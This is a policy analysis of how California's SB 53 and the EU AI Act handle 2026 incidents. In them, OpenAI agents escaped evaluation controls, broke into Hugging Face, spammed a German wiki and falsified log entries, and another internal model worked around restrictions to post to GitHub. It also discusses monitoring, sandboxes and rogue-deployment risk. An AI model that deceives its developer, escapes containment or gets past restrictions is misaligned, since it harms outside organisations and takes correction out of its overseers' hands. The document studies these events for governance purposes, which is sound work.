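The remaining requirement is an increase in catastrophic risk. It's hard to believe the chance of a disaster was unchanged after hundreds of agents attacked a real company together, but the statute requires that the model deceive its developer "in a manner that demonstrates" the added risk. The frightening part of the episode was the break-in at Hugging Face, and the deception of OpenAI was petty by comparison. Read literally, the clause probably doesn't cover the breach, though a cautious developer might have reported it anyway. The case for a report would have been much stronger under the July version, which had no such condition.

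### What state officials said

None of that reasoning comes from the state. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article in the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later added that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Neither of them said which definition or condition decided the matter.

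Snow also spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their finding about falsified entries, which is the most relevant public evidence on the deception clause, the one definition in doubt. Cal OES may have had confidential information by then, but if not, it reached its view without this evidence.

At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee that examined SB 53, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The secrecy rules help explain why. Cal OES may share incident reports with the legislature but doesn't have to, and its first yearly summary wasn't due until 2027.

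Mission Local says the law didn't cover the incidents disclosed later either, including the German wiki and the breaches by Anthropic's models. This is plausible for the wiki, since posting spam doesn't hurt anyone.

### The attorney general's investigation

A breach that falls below the reporting threshold can still lead to a lawsuit. In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and, at the end of the month, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models. Bonta said developers have a legal responsibility to ensure that their models don't commit cyberattacks, "either during model testing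 and development" or after release.

The announcement doesn't specify which law OpenAI may have broken. It mentions two new state laws, on companion chatbots and on toys that contain chatbots, but not SB 53. If Bonta used SB 53, the duty to follow one's own safety framework looks more promising than the duty to report. He could ask whether OpenAI followed its framework in responding to the warnings of May and June. He could also rely on older laws that don't concern frontier models.

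The subpoena is the first step in California's response that doesn't depend on OpenAI's voluntary cooperation. Bonta can seek records about OpenAI's safeguards and its internal investigation, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had already strengthened its safeguards (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that Iowa's attorney general is leading a group from 15 states that also wants information about the breach.

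But an investigation that opens in September is too late to help anyone prepare for an attack in July. It may establish what OpenAI knew and when, and a penalty could make other developers more careful.

### Proposals to strengthen the law

On August 22, OpenAI itself asked California to toughen SB 53, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. Under its proposals, developers would have to monitor their models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past other organisations' security and expose confidential information. They would also have to maintain cybersecurity measures throughout development, with particular attention to models that try to get round internal controls.

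These proposals fit the July failure well because the agents escaped during an evaluation. But they would require developers to monitor and contain agents, and a developer could do all of that and still have nothing to report to Cal OES under the current definitions.

Sources disagree about how big a reversal this was. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Diario TI calls the shift a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom asked for state rules to be harmonised with federal and international ones and never named the bill. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is better documented.

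CBS News reported that by early October Newsom had signed two bills meant to strengthen safeguards on AI systems, as well as an executive order that calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. California's 2026 audit legislation is part of the wider American effort to put outside checks on developers. As described, none of these measures would change what counts as a critical safety incident.

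Newsom's office defends SB 53 as a law "designed to be updated", which is true of some parts. Every year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to revise the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who is covered. The review doesn't extend to the definition of a critical safety incident, and Cal OES can't widen that definition by regulation. The legislature will have to change the statute if Californians are to hear about the next breach of this kind.

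### Did the law fail its first test?

Wiener thinks the veto of SB 1047 was a mistake, and he told Mission Local that he believes the bill would have covered the breach. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, argues that the state could have begun to set up mandatory audits. They may well be right about audits, because an auditor with access to OpenAI's records might have asked why agents were reaching the internet in May. The argument for the kill switch is weaker, because OpenAI could already stop its tests, but it let them continue despite the warnings.

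The critics can also cite the legislature's findings in SB 53, which describe timely reporting as essential so that authorities learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks". Three of the four definitions apply only after harm has occurred, when the risk has already emerged.

Different wording in the law might have led to a report before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, so if the law had covered any unauthorised escape from a developer's controls, a report would have been due by mid-June, about a month before the attack. OpenAI discovered the takeover of an internal service on July 5. A 15-day deadline for reporting that takeover would have expired on July 20, a week after the attack ended, while SB 1047's 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 8, three days before the attack began. The definition of what must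 be reported matters more than the deadline, though both matter. A report helps only if someone at Cal OES can understand it and persuade the developer to stop, because SB 53 gives the office no power to order a halt.

Defenders of the law reply that it was never meant to work like this. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says lawmakers deliberately chose transparency over control, to build up the information that later policy will need. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* goes further and calls the law's narrowness a strength, because it lets lawmakers base rules on demonstrated risks and leaves room for experiment.

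Another worry is that stricter duties would backfire. In Buie-Moltz (2026), *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, the business professor Timothy Laseter warns that companies may hide problems if a report automatically brings punishment or a shutdown. OpenAI announced the breach on July 21, even though SB 53 didn't require it to if Cal OES is right. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki until outside researchers exposed it. The worry is also mostly about punishment, and a company would have much less reason to hide an incident if the report were confidential and carried no penalty for the incident itself. SB 53 already works roughly that way.

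The transparency defence convincingly answers people who expected SB 53 to prevent a breakout. It is much less convincing on incident reporting, where the law fell short as a source of information. The reporting system didn't require anyone to record a risk that had been demonstrated and was just the kind that is supposed to guide future rules.

People who helped to design the approach seem to see the problem. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out laws like SB 53 that the Carnegie Endowment published in November 2026, calls the act a critical first step and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The guide is hardly neutral, since one coauthor, Cuéllar, helped to lead the governor's expert group and has since moved to Anthropic, and another now works for Cal OES. Even so, it says that California still has to ensure that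 the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and it lists the sorting of incident reports among the choices that will shape how the state manages these risks for years.

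## The European Union's rules on loss of control

The European Union's rules fit the Hugging Face breach better than California's do. They explicitly require developers to assess the risk of loss of control, and their deadline for reporting a serious cyberattack applies even if the attack injures nobody. They also give a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, the power to inspect a model and restrict its sale, which California's SB 53 gives to no one. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, but has mainly asked questions so far.

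### A binding article and a voluntary code

Article 55 of the AI Act is the binding part of these rules. It applies to providers, the companies that put a model on the European market, if their model carries "systemic risk", a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes such a risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks.

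Article 55 is short and never mentions loss of control. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025, spells out the article's duties in ten commitments. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the chapter as independent experts, whom the Commission had appointed nine months before publication. They revised it over several rounds of comments from AI developers, civil society and other specialists, but developers didn't lead the writing.

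A provider can sign the Code to show that it complies with Article 55, although signing isn't conclusive proof. A provider that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta's refusal left it bound by Article 55 but not by the Code's deadlines and testing methods. This matters because Meta's models, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, were involved in recent hacking incidents, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

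### What providers have to examine

The Code describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough, even if nobody is hurt. A model that staff can switch off but can no longer retrain would therefore qualify, and so would one whose shutdown command works only nine times in ten, because that isn't reliable.

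Providers also get a list of features that might give rise to systemic risks. It's in the full text of the chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, and it has three parts:

- *Capabilities*, or what a model can do. The list includes working autonomously, planning far ahead, recognising a test, evading human oversight, copying or improving itself, and automating AI research.
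- *Propensities*, or what a model tends to do. These include misalignment with human intent, harmful resistance to having its goals changed, "colluding" with other AI systems, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in its place would have.
- *Circumstances*, such as the tools a model can use, how closely people supervise it and how secure the provider's infrastructure is.

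The list is a year older than the attack on Hugging Face, but several entries fit the attack closely, including collusion, lawlessness and access to tools. The Code evidently covers this sort of failure, and a provider following it had no excuse for overlooking it. But the list only identifies sources of risk, and doesn't prescribe a separate test for each entry or a score that a model must reach.

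### One scenario from start to finish

Suppose a provider plans to sell a coding agent. One of the provider's engineers worries that the agent could switch off the log of its actions, copy itself to a rented server and keep running there after staff try to stop it.

The provider first has to identify the risk. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must include, whatever it thinks of its own model. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The provider then writes out scenarios such as the engineer's. It decides how many to write and in how much detail, but the Code requires both to be "appropriate".

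Staff then analyse the risk by gathering evidence from outside the company, such as research papers and incident databases, and testing the agent. The tests have to meet the state of the art and minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Testers should get enough computing power, a version of the model with as few safety restrictions as possible, and enough time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

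Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed as safe or the provider searched early and found nobody suitable. After the tests, the provider works out how the agent could cause serious harm once a log is disabled, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. The estimate can use probabilities or terms such as "unlikely" and "high impact".

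The provider then compares the result with its own acceptance criteria. For loss of control, these must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do. In the engineer's scenario, an agent in the lowest tier might be able to disable the log when someone tells it how. An agent in the next tier could copy itself to a server if it had the password, and one in the highest could do both without help or detection. The Code doesn't supply any tiers, so these are invented. It requires only that at least one tier be beyond the model's current abilities and that the provider leave a safety margin in case its tests or safeguards are worse than it believes.

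The tiers do not have to account for a model's propensities. Leaving them out makes sense for a very capable model, because good behaviour in tests may not last, but a weaker model with a strong tendency to break rules could then end up in a low tier.

If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has fixed the problem. It could delay the release, limit who has access, monitor the model's reasoning, or remove training data that encourages bad behavior. After making changes, the provider repeats the identification, analysis and comparison. The Code also classes AI models as "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and spies, and suggests sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) to stop a model from copying itself out.

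Finally, the provider sends the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the day the model goes on sale. In it, the provider must justify its decision to proceed and state what would undermine that justification. The report must also include the test results, at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, and any available reports by outside evaluators. If the AI Office considers that the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The provider must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months unless little has changed.

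A provider doesn't need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. Two companies with the same test results could both follow the Code and still make opposite decisions about release, because they set different limits on acceptable risk. But each would have to explain its decision to a regulator that can demand the supporting evidence, which is a stronger check than publishing a framework and waiting for critics to respond.

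### Which incidents a provider must report

Signatories have to report an incident if they know or reasonably suspect that their model directly or indirectly led to one of the harms below.

| Result | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
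| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the provider is doing about it. The provider must send a follow-up at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. By then it must have analysed the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or that the model bypassed.

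The five-day deadline matters most for the breakouts of 2026. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face on July 20, so a report would have been due by July 25. OpenAI might also have had to file an earlier report on the takeover of an internal service, which it discovered on July 5. The Code counts a model's theft of its own weights as a breach, so an attack on the provider's own systems can qualify. If the takeover was "serious", that report was due by July 10, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI could dispute that the takeover was serious, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers testing before release.

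The time limit starts only when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time than one that catches its agents quickly. To limit this problem, the Code has providers search media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of their own models.

The five-day rule also has a legal weakness. Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches aren't on that list, and under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail over competing readings. A provider could therefore argue that stolen credentials did no serious harm to property and that the law required no report. This argument would be easier for a company outside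 the Code to make than for a signatory, which has promised to report such breaches within five days.

Deceptive behaviour that harms nobody is not reportable as a serious incident. The Code's broad definition of deception includes a model detecting a test and deliberately doing badly on it, but deception is not among the triggers for a report. If a model falsifies its log and staff catch it before anything else happens, this is at most a "near miss", which the Code defines as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't.

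The rules set no separate deadline for reporting near misses. A provider must consider them when it assesses risks, and must update its Model Report if one seriously weakens the case for accepting the model's risks. It then has to send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of completing it. The AI Office could eventually learn about the falsified log this way, but the provider decides whether the episode was serious enough to require an update.

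California's law is better on this point, at least as written, because it has a deception clause. The European rules better cover theft and sabotage that cause no injury, which the known breakouts mostly involved.

### From general questions to questions about the breakouts

OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the European Commission on their hacking incidents, according to a July 31 Reuters story carried by the Financial Express. Two days later, the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, including the power to compel the companies to answer. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions "AI acting outside human control" among the risks the rules address. The Commission also announced a secure channel through which people who work with AI providers can report violations. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting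 of the Code had recommended such a channel a year earlier.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, had found the AI Office very cooperative until then. Borak reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Those whose models carry systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

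Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the contents of the requests to the Act's scientific panel on October 9. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The requests also covered outside testing and the monitoring of models in use. In a speech in Dublin on October 14, Virkkunen called the requests the start of enforcement, without naming any company.

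On the day of the Dublin speech, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named the companies, reporting that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin, the report also said that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office had found these insufficient and sent formal requests. These requests were probably part of the August round, because Virkkunen later spoke of only one round before November.

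The next step is better documented because Virkkunen described it to four Portuguese journalists. On November 6, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions specifically about the incidents. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the office asked how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices afterwards.

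Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had filed incident reports, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). One report presumably concerned the German wiki, since Alex Bores asked in September about OpenAI's answers to the European Union. Spam on a wiki doesn't clearly fit any of the four categories of harm. If OpenAI did report it, the company either took a broad view of its duty to report or decided that not reporting it would look worse.

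But the reports to the Commission were incomplete. Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The second problem is harder for a regulator to solve, because a company can't report an escape it hasn't noticed, and a fine for late reporting would do little to improve its monitoring. Better monitoring has to come from the Code's other commitments, which the AI Office had begun to ask about in August.

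Virkkunen also told the journalists that the Commission always starts by requesting information and could still open investigations. By her account, it had not yet opened one by November 9, so Euronews' word "investigating" seems to refer to an inquiry by letter.

### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Act also lets a panel of independent scientists prompt an inquiry by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, so an inquiry doesn't depend on the office noticing the problem itself. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert needs a simple majority and must give the facts and reasons behind it. The Commission can respond by demanding documents, evaluating the model or requesting safety measures. It can also designate a model as having systemic risk, which brings the provider under Article 55. If a third of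 its members agree, the panel can ask the Commission to get information from a provider.

The panel was supposed to matter most in the year before August 2026, when Article 55 already applied but the AI Office had few means of enforcing it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during that year. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel until June 1, 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). By then ten of the twelve months had passed, and OpenAI's agents had been posting on the German wiki for a week.

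The panel's 60 members are well qualified to judge the breakouts. They include Hjalmar Wijk, who co-wrote the METR and Redwood analysis of the July attack, and Charlotte Stix, who co-wrote Apollo Research's scale of loss-of-control scenarios. Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the drafting of the Code, are also members. On October 9 the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The European Commission's account of the panel, last updated on November 5, mentions this meeting but no alert. The panel met again on November 23.

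An alert would add less now than it would have a year ago, because the AI Office can send requests without one. It could still speed up a direct evaluation of a model, and it would put the views of independent scientists on record, making it harder for the Commission to drop the matter.

### Powers the AI Office has yet to use

As of early December 2026, the strongest measure that the AI Office was publicly known to have taken against a developer was a request for information. A lawyer at Sidley Austin told The Next Web that the Commission can fine a company for refusing such a request or giving misleading answers. METR and Redwood had no such power when OpenAI set the limits of their review.

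Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can also evaluate a model directly if the information it has gathered is insufficient or if the scientific panel issues an alert. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Virkkunen's complaint that the Commission lacked the full picture comes close to meeting the first condition. Detailed rules on access to models and on fines took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, so the office also has the procedure it needs.

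The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before Anthropic agreed in June to share it, The Next Web reports. In a similar case today, the AI Office could compel the developer to give access.

The AI Office can also restrict a model's availability on the European market. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) describes this power as part of the August change. Restriction is a serious threat to a company with many European customers, but it is poorly suited to the July attack, because most of the agents ran on an internal research model. The Commission can't withdraw a model that isn't on sale, and keeping a model out of Europe doesn't stop a company from testing it in California.

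Fines don't have that limitation and can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must open proceedings, share its preliminary findings and let the company respond, so a penalty by December for the summer's incidents would have been surprising.

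Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission is unwilling to use these powers, but it may lack the staff to use them well. The Next Web reported in July that the enforcing unit had 36 people, and Agence Europe reported in June that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs had called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 in total to implement the Act. They had also assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules, and warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. Reading answers from more than 30 companies is a lot of work for a unit of that size, which also has to evaluate models and follow up on incidents.

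## Rules for models used only inside the company

About 95 per cent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use. California's SB 53 explicitly deals with internal use. The EU's AI Act is much less clear, and since the summer of 2026 lawyers and the European Commission have publicly disagreed about whether it applies to a model that nobody has sold.

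### Why internal use matters

Apollo Research argued for governing internal use in an April 2025 report. On loss of control, Apollo worried mainly that a company might use a misaligned system to do AI research.

The newest model usually works inside the company before anyone outside can use it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), by Pistillo of Apollo Research, points out that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. A model may also get its broadest access when it does research. To help train its successor, it may need permission to change the training code, the successor's weights, or the tools that monitor both. A misaligned model could use that access to weaken the monitoring or pass its own aims on to the next model, which would be more capable and do more of the research. After a few generations of models, staff might no longer understand their systems well enough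 to correct them, and no customer or regulator would have seen what was happening.

Before Apollo raised the issue, a 2024 national security memorandum from President Biden had told the Department of Commerce to test whether models could automate the development of other models. Pistillo also quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who in 2025 called the decision to let AI systems train themselves "the ultimate risk". In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

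One reasonable objection to regulating internal use is that it is itself a precaution. A company that tries a model on its own staff first has few users to watch and can withdraw access quickly. If the law treated the first internal use like a public release, companies might cut short the stage at which they find problems most easily. This is a good argument against requiring permission for every internal use, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to assess the risk and tell someone what they found.

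### What California receives

SB 53 takes the lighter approach of requiring a large developer's published safety framework to describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* quotes the law as including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". This duty applies before anything has gone wrong, whereas most of the duty to report incidents applies only after an injury. But it covers only catastrophic risk, so a company could comply without mentioning agents that steal another firm's credentials if it saw no foreseeable way for the theft to lead to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

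The developer must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer picks and announces in writing, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The provision doesn't specify which tests to run or which questions to answer. Because it refers to "any assessment", a developer that does little assessment has little to report. The developer still can't avoid the subject completely, because its framework has to explain how it assesses these risks and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't follow that framework.

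The text of the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, gives Cal OES clear instructions for incident reports and very few for these summaries.

| | Incident reports from developers | Internal-use summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Must Cal OES review them? | Yes | Not stated |
| May the state pass them on? | Yes, to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | Not stated |
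| Must they feed into an anonymised yearly report? | Yes, from 2027 | Not stated |
| Can the public request them? | No | No |

The statute does require Cal OES to restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know and to protect them from access by anyone else.

The law doesn't forbid Cal OES from reading the summaries it receives and raising concerns with the company, so the office can presumably do both. But it doesn't have to read them, even if one contains alarming information. It also has no express permission to show them to legislators who might act on them. The July 2025 version of the bill would have avoided most of these problems by requiring companies to publish the assessments.

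In late May, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. If the company was filing summaries every three months, the next one was due by late August, and possibly before the attack began on July 11. It would have mentioned those agents only if OpenAI had assessed them as a source of catastrophic risk. That seems unlikely, because the leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet know about the message board. Nobody outside the company and the state can check what OpenAI filed.

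### Does the AI Act reach a model that nobody sells?

The duties in Article 55 depend on a company placing its model on the European market. The Act defines this as making the model available for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Several other provisions seem to keep laboratory work out:

- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service.
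- Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 3(63) leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before market release out of the definition of a general-purpose model.
- Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that the duties should not apply to a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes". Those processes must not be essential to providing a product or service to others, and they must not affect people's rights.

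The conditions in the recital narrow the apparent exemption for internal models. A model that writes much of the code for a product sold in Europe may well be essential to that product. A recital also can't override an article, though courts use recitals to interpret the articles.

Pistillo argues that much internal use is covered. His argument runs as follows:

1. An agent is a model connected to tools, which makes it an "AI system" in the Act's terms.
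2. A company puts a system "into service" when it supplies the system for its own use in the Union, so a sale isn't necessary.
3. According to another passage of Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.
4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore begin when the company's own staff start using the agent.

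The Commission's guidelines give this reading some support because they list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. Under it, the exemption for testing in Article 2(8) still applies, but only until the model is first deployed internally.

The exemption for scientific research is harder to define, because the Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research and defines neither. Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation, which looks at scale and purpose. By that test, a laboratory that trains a deliberately flawed model to study misalignment would be exempt, but a company that uses a model to improve the training of its next product would not. He admits that the comparison has problems. Some plainly scientific projects, such as the particle collider at CERN, are enormous. EU privacy law counts technological development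 as scientific research, and discoveries made in pure research may end up in products.

The phrase "in the Union" is a bigger difficulty. Step 2 may fail if American staff run an agent on American servers, and Pistillo says it is unclear how the phrase will be interpreted. He suggests another route, because the Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. That might apply to a company that sends an agent's research results to its European office, but not to one that keeps everything in California. His paper calls the Act's scope an open question, and the paper had not been reviewed when he posted it.

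After the Hugging Face breach, Andrš (2026) raised the question again in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and warned companies not to assume that an in-house model is out of scope.

The Commission has taken a narrower position than Pistillo. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that an unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU.

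Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent has escaped.

On escapes, Scannell has the better reading of the text. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and a company that fails to contain an agent hasn't supplied it to anyone. The exception for testing in real-world conditions doesn't help the Commission either. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* says the development exemption doesn't cover such testing, but the term refers to a temporary trial with human participants and prior approval from the authorities, which doesn't describe a break-in.

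His broader claim goes too far. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the duties apply throughout a model's lifecycle, which in the Commission's view starts with the large pre-training run. Companies that signed the Code of Practice also agreed to assess systemic risks during development. A company's conduct during testing can therefore matter if it later sells the model in Europe.

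The remaining case is a model that is never for sale, such as the one behind most of the July attack. Here the escape may matter less than how OpenAI used the model beforehand. OpenAI has said that a small number of staff used a model of this kind for research. If it was the same model, and some of those staff or their results were in Europe, then under Pistillo's argument it was already in service, and the July test would not count as testing before it entered service. If OpenAI had only ever tested the model, the case for the exemption looks strong. The AI Office needs to find out who used the model, for what and where.

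Even if courts accept the official's theory, the AI Office would gain authority over an internal model only after the model had escaped, so it could punish a company for bad containment but not inspect the containment in advance. In its first requests for information, the office nevertheless asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of. It can justify that question for models on the European market, but a company might refuse to answer it for its other models.

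### What companies did without an order

OpenAI restricted an internal model in 2026 without any regulator telling it to. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on July 20, 2026, describes a model trained for long-running tasks and given to a limited group inside the company. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests before internal use had missed.

One failure happened during an evaluation based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a benchmark for training a small language model quickly. The model found an improvement, which it had been told to report only in Slack, the company's messaging app. Under the benchmark's public rules, entrants submit their code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. According to IT Brief UK, the model followed the public rules and spent about an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions meant to block it. Earlier models had given up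 at that point.

OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests from the failures it had seen, worked on the model's alignment, and gave users more visibility and control. It also began monitoring whole sequences of actions, because steps that are each permitted can together lead to an unauthorized outcome. After these changes, it restored limited access.

OpenAI says the experience supports "iterative deployment", extending access in stages and learning from each one. The claim has some merit, because the company found the problem while few people were using the model. But the model had posted to a public website from inside the company, so limiting the number of users did not confine the effects to the company.

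OpenAI attributes the pause to the incidents, not to any law. SB 53 probably wouldn't have required it to report the GitHub episode, because nobody was hurt and an unwanted code submission hardly makes a catastrophe more likely. The company didn't apply the same caution everywhere. On July 7 it resumed hacking tests despite earlier warnings, and during those tests its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the break-in on the day it published its account.

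Before any law required it, developers had also begun to measure how well models do AI research. Pistillo notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for this ability in their safety frameworks. In its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that models able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher might not be very far away. Reports like this accompany released models, but the model doing the research may be unreleased.

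METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closest to filling that gap. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust. It expected the risk to grow substantially within months.

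### Does secrecy make the duties empty?

SB 53's confidential reporting is easy to criticize. A company chooses its own schedule and methods, the state doesn't have to read the summaries it receives, and the public never sees them. A developer could send vague summaries for years without anyone comparing them with a rival's.

Defenders of secrecy can answer that companies write more openly when competitors and journalists aren't reading. Some commenters on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* worried that the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements would lead companies that fear a penalty to say less about catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts. Others replied that the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith and requires some publication anyway. The ban presumably covers statements to Cal OES too, so secrecy removes the risk of bad headlines but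 not the legal risk.

Some evidence supports the defenders. The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic told them about their hacking incidents before the public knew. But Constantin reported that the AI Office later found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

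METR's project is a better test because it combined private access with a public report. The companies couldn't veto the report, but they could redact their own information, and any of them could have quietly withdrawn before approving what METR might disclose. METR admits that it removed interesting supporting details and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its core assessment. The public still learned that four leading developers might be unable to rule out small rogue deployments. SB 53 doesn't require any of its confidential summaries to include such a finding.

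The main weakness of the California summaries, more than their secrecy, is that Cal OES has no duty to have experts read them or to publish a conclusion. METR did both with the material it reviewed. The legislature could require Cal OES to review the summaries and put anonymised findings in its yearly report, while still keeping them confidential. For now, a summary may be most useful after an accident, if the attorney general obtains it and compares what the company told the state with what its staff knew.

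## American audit laws, federal action and lawsuits

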